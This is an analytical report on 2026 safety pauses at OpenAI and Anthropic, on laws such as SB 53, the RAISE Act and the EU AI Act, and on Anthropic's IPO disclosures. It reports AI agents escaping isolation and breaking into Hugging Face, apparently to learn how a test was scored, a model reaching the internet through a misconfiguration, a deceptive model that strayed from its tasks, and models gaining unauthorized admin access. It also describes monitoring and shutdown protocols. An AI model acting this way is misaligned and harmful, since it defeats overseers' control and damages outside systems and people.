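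Even the duty to get an outside review is uncertain. It applies to reports on "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as models that Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold. But the company based its decision on models it expects to build. On 9 November, a day before the filing, it published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having any model that requires a review. In the summary of its plans, the company does promise a review at this point, and since METR had just finished one, it will probably not rely on the loophole.

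Anthropic also made a promise that its safety policy didn't require. At the end of November, Amodei said the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short the wait was. Häggström supposes that six further generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks.

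In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. This pledge is also conditional, and its consequence is as strong as the one Anthropic removed in February. It includes no test for whether the condition has been met, and Anthropic alone decides whether it has.

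## Pauses and withheld models

Written policies leave developers plenty of room to carry on, yet OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, delayed or withheld work for safety reasons at least eight times in 2026. Each time the company made the decision itself. (The government's June order against Anthropic's models was a different matter, and so was the launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited for 12 days at the government's request.)

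Most of these pauses affected training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it practices tasks and the training process rewards success. A model learning to use computers must practice on computers, so it can do damage during RL, long before its release.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | Length | Condition for resuming |
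| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, April: Mythos Preview | Its hacking ability | General release | Limited access, development | 63 days until the wider launch of a similar model | Added safeguards |
| OpenAI, July: a long-running model | Incidents in internal use | Internal use | Unclear | Unclear | A rebuilt safety system |
| OpenAI, July: research runs | Hugging Face break-in | Runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Other research, products | Varied by run | Tighter security, checked run by run |
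| OpenAI, July or August: RL training | Hugging Face break-in | RL on the latest models meant for release | Other research, products | Two weeks | Hardened systems, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August: Astra | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Release, parts of development, the largest RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | 25 days from the announcement to the decision to release | Sufficient safeguards, more evidence of alignment |
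| OpenAI, September: frontier training | A research model reached the internet | Training and testing of the most capable models | Products | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September: GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release planned for October | Work on a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November instead | None known |
| Anthropic, November: next model | A higher standard that it set itself | Pretraining | Products, other research | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

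Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have announced nothing comparable. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with measures such as slower launches and early releases to selected partners, although every major developer had recently reported cyber incidents. The other companies' silence is weak evidence that they have not delayed launches, because a developer can put off a launch unnoticed if it never announced a date.

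### The break-in at Hugging Face

The incident behind several of these pauses happened during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to see everything the models could do. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

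The known damage grew over the following months. OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, involved at least two outside companies. By mid-August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, though much of it may have been unrelated to the July test.

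### OpenAI's summer

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way of running code, then examined each kind of work before letting it resume. It also stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Separately, OpenAI had paused the internal use of a new model built for long tasks.

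On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, its next major model (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). That level calls for safeguards even during development, so the company paused parts of the work, but it said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August.

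On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to be rated critical. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said its safeguards were now good enough to release the model.

The exact dates of the two-week RL pause are unclear, but according to Axios, Altman had said by 30 July that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. If Altman meant the same pause, it began before OpenAI had applied its critical threshold to Astra, so the break-in, rather than the policy, caused it. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing policy.

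OpenAI's slowing of Astra is a better example of a developer acting on its policy. Astra had played no part in the break-in, and OpenAI had defined the critical level years before any of its models came near it. In September, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company would slow or stop work it could not sufficiently safeguard, "as required per our preparedness framework". But OpenAI applied the threshold only weeks after the worst security incident in its history, when it had strong reason to be careful, so the decision is less impressive than it would have been in a quiet month.

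The government's role is also hard to judge. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay. But the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market two months earlier, so OpenAI might well have volunteered partly to avoid an order.

### A second escape

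On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. Hours later it decided to stop training again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

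The company later gave a different reason for the pause: a research model had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates this escape to 2 September, while other accounts give 20 September. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. If those dates are right, the pause had lasted five days when the public heard about it.

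OpenAI's standards for restarting were still unfinished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. A safety case is a full, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, of the kind regulators expect in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this "an aspirational north star".

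OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack its own defenses. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from isolated machines and new routes to the internet. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, reported several further vulnerabilities on 22 October. It isn't clear how many of these weaknesses remained when training restarted on 1 October, but at the least, outsiders could still find fault with the defenses OpenAI was confident in.

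The November document describes the changes the company had made by then and divides its protections into three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model needs a review before moving to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that frontier training now takes place offline, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

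An off switch that works in 35 seconds is an improvement, but someone still has to decide to use it. OpenAI's August rules are more informative about that decision. OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which most of the written policies do not do. The procedure covers individual runs, though, and OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to stop a whole generation of models.

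### The model that failed its tests

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results stopping a release. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

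OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons not to sell a product that its own tests had marked as unreliable, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them. The case is weaker evidence of what would happen with a model that passed every test customers care about but failed one they don't care about.

### Two decisions at Anthropic

Anthropic withheld Mythos in April before anything had gone wrong outside the company. It had found that the model could discover and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. Its safety policy no longer contained the pledge to pause and probably didn't require it to withhold the model, but the company evidently thought the danger was obvious enough to do so anyway.

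The delay in November is the most interesting case, because there was no escape, failed test or government order. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. Amodei adds that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the work further if necessary.

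When Anthropic met the threshold for automated AI research in November, its safety policy required it to work on security and alignment, but not to delay anything. Anthropic wanted the extra time for that same work, so the policy may have helped to cause a delay that it didn't require. If so, the company's own concern about future models slowed it down, as one would hope if its warnings were sincere.

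Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic slowed down. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, the reader Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to safety work. That is stronger evidence than a changed schedule, since those employees would know if they hadn't been moved.

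### Were the pauses really about safety?

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that cynics might suspect the developers of trying to shut out competitors, rein in spending before selling shares, or hide a shortage of computing power. Siegler also thought the developers might not like what they were seeing.

The theory about computing power fits OpenAI's conduct badly. The company estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed amount of computing power, it could do only 1/1.2, or about 83%, as much of that work. A company that was merely short of computing power would be unlikely to choose a cover story that used more of it. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after its shares started trading, too late for the delay to improve its accounts for the sale.

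This overhead is one of the few drawbacks of the pauses that anyone has quantified. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its two training pauses add up to 25 days. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and public test scores roughly support him. At the pace OpenAI's models improved between August 2025 and April 2026, six weeks of progress adds about 1.3 points on Epoch AI's index. In May, the first developer was 3 points ahead of the fourth.

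Rivals seem to have kept advancing while OpenAI paused. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covers those months, and no rival is known to have slowed down in response. Axios reported that in August Anthropic responded to the pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might call for one. This is hard to reconcile with the cyber incidents that Anthropic, like its rivals, had reported.

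OpenAI nevertheless released a new flagship in November, so its pauses clearly didn't stop it from competing. After July, slowing down even if its rivals didn't was probably in OpenAI's own interest. A second break-in would have hurt OpenAI far more than its rivals, while a delay of a few weeks would have done it little harm. By the same reasoning, OpenAI has much less reason to pause over a danger that everyone would share.

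### When developers went ahead

OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol after the break-in. In a later test based on the incident, the model tried to compromise the surrounding security systems in 56% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards included in customers' versions, which it believes would have prevented the July incident. That gave it a reason to keep the model on sale, but the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the safeguards work.

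OpenAI released Astra with a critical rating. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters are supposed to catch the requests it doesn't refuse, and OpenAI restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. This is how a conditional pledge is meant to work, with safeguards in place before release, though OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

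Eight days after that decision, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought developers might need to slow down. He was worried that automated research was advancing while monitoring became less reliable. OpenAI was relying on that kind of safeguard for Astra, but it announced no pause in response to his warning. It stopped training later that month only after a model had reached the internet.

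### Missing evidence

Of the eight cases, four followed incidents, two followed the discovery of a dangerous ability and one followed poor test results. Only Anthropic's delay in November had no such trigger. But these are only the cases that companies announced or reporters discovered. Developers have a reason to publicize pauses if they want to look responsible, and to call them something else if they fear for their share price. Researchers may also have dropped dangerous projects so early that there was never a pause to announce.

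It is also impossible to observe what the companies would have done if they had never warned of catastrophe. Most businesses would switch off software that had broken into another company's computers, whatever they had previously said about extinction. Years of warnings may still have made OpenAI quicker to recognize the danger, or given its safety staff more authority to insist on a pause, but eight cases with no comparison group aren't enough to tell.

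Some of the uncertainty is easier to remove. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's. Such an evaluator could compare the training schedule before and after an announced delay and check what the computers were used for during it. Amodei says Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, so someone outside the company may be able to answer Archimedes by January.

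## Laws on published safety policies and warnings to investors

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large frontier developer for breaking its own published safety policy. New York will be able to do so from January 2027. The EU has its own rules, and a code of practice fills in the details. A developer that sells shares may also have to compensate investors if it misleads them about a danger.

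### Three laws on safety policies

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers covered | Those using over 10²⁶ operations to train a model; full duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Two tiers, much as in California | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Required text | Public safety framework; public report with each new model | Public framework; disclosures to the state | Framework and model reports for the Commission; public summaries where necessary |
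| Must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Signatories promise to; the Act's own duties apply anyway |
| Changing it | Allowed; new text and reasons due within 30 days | Much as in California | Allowed; Commission receives the new text within five working days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
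| Enforcer | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No known fine | Not yet possible | Requests for information, no known fine |

The main duty in SB 53 is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't set a threshold itself or require anyone to pause.

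SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers models that the federal Kill Switch Act would apparently miss.

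Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The prohibition doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exemption in late amendments that also cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

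The last of these changes could matter a lot. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, so only one of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" might fit. That is the kind in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. But the law excludes such behavior during a test designed to elicit it, and as with the Kill Switch Act, it is unclear whether the exclusion covers OpenAI's test.

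The fine is tiny for companies of this size. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16,956 million in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A court might count several violations, but it would take a great many to affect a decision about a flagship model. The EU's 3% fine would be about $2 billion on a year of revenue at the same rate.

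California's Attorney General appears not to have collected any fines under SB 53 so far. Lawsuits against developers rest mostly on older law, such as consumer protection and negligence. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's policy therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, which were missing. OpenAI answered that the wording of its own policy was ambiguous, and that it had meant the rule for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

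### New York and the EU

New York's law was originally stricter than California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk (2026) describes the result as a two-tier system in which large developers must publish frameworks and adhere to them. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum fine as $1 million per violation.

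The RAISE Act differs mainly in who administers it. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, so it may be able to require more precise frameworks without new legislation. The department has long supervised banks and insurers and is used to asking companies for documents they are reluctant to share.

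In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act itself requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do that. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

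Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. They give the Commission their full framework, while the public may see only a summary. The public therefore learns less than in California, but the regulator learns more and can impose a far larger fine.

### Dropping a pause rule

Suppose a large developer has promised, in the framework it publishes under SB 53, not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests. On 1 June its tests show that a new model has this ability and that the filters stop only 95%. The developer wants to release the model on 10 June anyway.

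If it simply does so, it breaks its own framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine. Claiming to have followed the framework could be a second violation.

Alternatively, the developer can delete the rule on 5 June, publish the new text with its reasons that day and release the model on 10 June. SB 53 seems to allow this, because it doesn't require the developer to get approval or wait. The reasons can be weak as long as they aren't misleading.

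It might even delete the rule on 5 June and publish the change only on 5 July, since the law allows 30 days. This would be risky for a public release, because a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the steps it took to fulfill its framework on or before the release date. It would be hard to write that summary honestly without revealing the change. But the developer does not have to publish such a summary for a model that it uses only internally, so the public might not hear of the change for the full 30 days.

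In the EU, a signatory could also delete the rule, but it would have to send the new text to the Commission within days and would still need to judge the risk acceptable. If the Commission disagreed, it could fine the company for failing in its duties under the Act. A developer can therefore avoid a penalty by rewriting its policy in California, but not in the EU. Only the EU's rule is binding in the sense used here, although the Commission has not yet fined anyone under it.

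Anthropic did something like this in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. It published the new policy and its reasons, which is all the law would have required. The law probably didn't apply to the pledge, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53, and had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A developer can therefore keep its ambitious promises in a separate document from its enforceable ones, though the ban on misleading statements covers both.

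### The incentive to be vague

If a company can be punished only for breaking its own rules, it has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Promising to "apply safeguards that we consider appropriate" is much safer for the company than promising to stop 99% of dangerous requests.

This incentive is weak now because the fines are low. If a precise promise carries a 20% chance that the company will breach it and pay a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected cost is $200,000, which a developer might accept for the trust that a precise promise earns. With a maximum of $2 billion, the expected cost would be $400 million, and the developer's lawyers would scrutinize every number in the document. Raising the fines without saying what a framework must contain could therefore make the frameworks worse. A precise promise can also be used against a company in court and in the press, which probably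 worries companies more than the fines do.

Legislators could require particular contents, such as measurable thresholds and a stated consequence for crossing each one. This is open to Amodei's objection that a fixed list soon fills up with requirements that turn out to matter little. Legislators could also have an outside reviewer check whether a framework is specific enough for anyone to tell if the company has broken it. Or they could follow the EU and impose a duty to reduce the risk, whatever the company's own text promises.

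A less burdensome remedy would be to make developers announce any weakening 30 days before it takes effect. California now lets them announce it up to 30 days afterward. Advance notice would give staff, customers and regulators a chance to object while the old rule still applied. Someone would have to decide what counts as a weakening, and a company facing a real emergency might need an exception. But developers would still be free to choose their own rules, and the requirement would have delayed Anthropic's February change by only a month.

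Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, doesn't think the law is enough. On 3 September 2026 he joined the lead sponsors of the RAISE Act and of a similar Illinois law in publishing *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They asked frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, negotiated jointly and open to independent verification. They called coordinated pacing "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing" a catastrophe, because AI was moving faster than governments could act. They did not want the framework to replace regulation. But they sponsored the three strongest state laws and presumably know the limits of those laws better than anyone, and they still asked for a voluntary agreement.

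### Federal preemption

Congress could override all of these state laws, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. Early in 2026 the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) expected a challenge within months.

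By early December 2026, neither Congress nor a court appears to have displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Democratic majorities arriving in January make a simple ban on state rules less likely. A deal that replaces the state laws with a federal safety law is more plausible, and whether that would be an improvement depends on what the federal law contains. SB 53 already lets California designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own, and developers may then follow that standard instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it still breaks California law.

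### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times. Such a statement must include the main risk factors, or dangers that could cost investors money. On 18 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and received about $79 billion of the proceeds.

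The risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 pages at SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts them at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta had. Length is a poor measure of candor because lawyers add risk factors to protect their client, but some of these are unusual.

Anthropic worded its SEC filing carefully on extinction. It wrote that "concerns have been raised", both inside the company and by outsiders, that AI without proper safeguards could pose catastrophic or existential risks (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). In this passage, Anthropic does not say that it shares these concerns or give a probability like Amodei's 25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses the company of downplaying both the danger and its own willingness to pay for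 safety in order to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

Anthropic also admits to more immediate dangers in the filing. Its safeguards are incomplete, and people have already circumvented them. Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop a chemical or biological weapon. The models also do a growing share of the company's research, including its safety research, and have become better at concealing what they are doing. Nolan reports that Anthropic therefore expects it may become less able to measure whether they are aligned.

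The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. In one case, Mills writes, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

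Anthropic warned that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' expertise as well as their capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Shareholders would bear the uninsured part of such a loss until their money ran out, and victims would bear the rest.

Anthropic refers to competition throughout the filing. It told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that its models' capabilities could advance faster than its ability to develop and test safety measures for them. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and that it will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, apart from admitting embedded evaluators. If that is right, investors have backed a plan to do what many of the filing's warnings are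 about.

The company's obligations to its suppliers add to this pressure. By 2 November it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain payments could put Anthropic in default on other agreements.

Yet Anthropic also tells investors in the filing that safety may cost them money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. This is probably the delay that Amodei explained at the end of November. If so, investors could read about it in the prospectus before the shares started trading.

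### When disclosing a risk protects the company

Anthropic's warnings to investors do little to restrain it, because their legal purpose is to protect the company from lawsuits. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But if the statement described a danger accurately, an investor who later loses money because of that danger has no such claim, so the investor bears the loss.

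A shareholder will find it hard to sue if safety measures slow Anthropic down, and equally hard if Anthropic races ahead and one of its models causes a disaster of the kind described in the filing, because the filing warned investors of both risks.

One limit on this protection is that a company may not describe something as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for saying that its risks had not materially changed when it knew that a software flaw had exposed users' private data. In 2023 the same court allowed a suit against Facebook, which had warned that people might misuse its users' data when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. Facebook appealed, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2024 without deciding it. The investors in both cases sued under a provision that, unlike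 Section 11, requires intent, but the reasoning applies to Section 11 too.

Anthropic's lawyers evidently had this rule in mind. The filing states that people "have been" able to get around the company's safeguards and "may in the future again" do so. The same rule probably explains why Anthropic announced in its prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Once the company had decided that the threshold was met, leaving the earlier "may imminently meet" in the text would have invited a lawsuit. Here securities law made the company disclose a fact about safety within days.

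A developer can also lose the protection by describing its safeguards misleadingly, even if the description is an opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a sincere opinion in a registration statement if the company left out facts about how it had formed that opinion. A developer that wrote that it believed its safeguards were adequate could therefore be liable, even if it honestly believed so, if it didn't mention that its own security team had told it the opposite the week before.

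The sums at stake under Section 11 are much larger than any fine under SB 53. Damages are roughly the difference between what investors paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth later. If Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because a court found that the prospectus had hidden a serious failure, buyers of the 980 million shares could together claim up to $22.5 billion. Anthropic could reduce this by proving that part of the fall had other causes.

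A 1995 law protects companies from liability to investors for forward-looking statements, such as predictions about revenue or plans for new products, if the statements come with meaningful warnings or if the investors can't prove that the company knew they were false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, from this safe harbor. A company going public has no record of public reports against which investors could check its forecasts, and it has an especially strong reason to exaggerate. Courts may still excuse a forecast that comes with specific warnings, which is another reason a company might include 69,800 words of them.

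Anthropic was therefore under the strictest rules on the day its registration statement took effect. Investors have at most three years from the offering to sue under Section 11. To win a case over statements in later reports, they will generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and the safe harbor will cover forecasts in those reports.

All of this protects people who bought shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The framework and model reports required by SB 53 are a modest version of that, but they are backed by fines of up to $1 million. If the worst dangers in the filing came about, a claim for damages would be useless, because there might be no court and no one to sue.

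### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Company law might bind a developer in a way that investor warnings can't, if it gave control of the company to people who worry about catastrophe. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its stockholders' interests against other people's and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, its directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it, so almost any decision about releasing a model would pass.

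Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A wealthy person could afford that, but a member of the public harmed by the company's models could not sue under this duty without buying the shares. In practice, public benefit corporation status mainly protects directors who choose caution from claims that they should have maximized profit.

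Votes matter more. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out what each can do:

| Class | Holder | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and other investors | One vote per share |
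| N | Mainly strategic business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Generally elects and removes the majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so the other shareholders could not outvote them to make Anthropic go faster, even if they all agreed. Investors can still sell their shares, which would hurt employees who own stock and make it harder to raise money for computing.

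The trust, the more interesting check, could presumably use its board majority to replace a chief executive who ignored the company's own warnings. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he expects it to run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He also thinks it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. For now, then, the people who gave the warnings also decide how much to heed them. If they are sincere, that is better than control by shareholders who never believed the warnings, but it offers no protection if they change their minds.

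OpenAI, which restructured in October 2025, also runs its business as a public benefit corporation, but a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, and its safety committee can stop a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring after OpenAI agreed to conditions. One condition is that on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and disregard the financial interests of stockholders.

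On paper this is stricter than Anthropic's balancing duty, and two public officials outside the company have an agreement they can try to enforce. OpenAI can't rewrite that agreement alone, the way it can rewrite its safety policy. The weakness is that, at the time of the restructuring, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

OpenAI's history is also a reason to be careful about relying on formal powers. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which then controlled the company outright, dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

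## Developers' warnings as evidence in court

Plaintiffs suing a developer can quote what its chief executive said in 2015, even if the company has since rewritten its safety policy or no longer agrees with the remark. In 2026 Florida, California and a coalition of nonprofits all sued frontier developers and quoted the companies' warnings in their complaints. No court appears to have decided yet how much weight to give those warnings.

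### How a warning gets into evidence

American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered as proof of its own truth. But a claimant may use a party's own words against it, so Anthropic couldn't have Amodei's 25% estimate excluded as hearsay. In a suit against several companies, this exception wouldn't let the claimant use the estimate against Google, because Amodei speaks only for Anthropic. In California's state courts, an employee's words generally count as the company's only if the employee had authority to speak for it, which covers a chief executive's essay but probably not a junior researcher's post.

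A warning can also show what a company knew. For this purpose, the warning does not have to be true, and it can come from anyone, as long as the company received it. If an engineer emails the managers that a test environment leaks, the email is evidence that they had notice of the problem.

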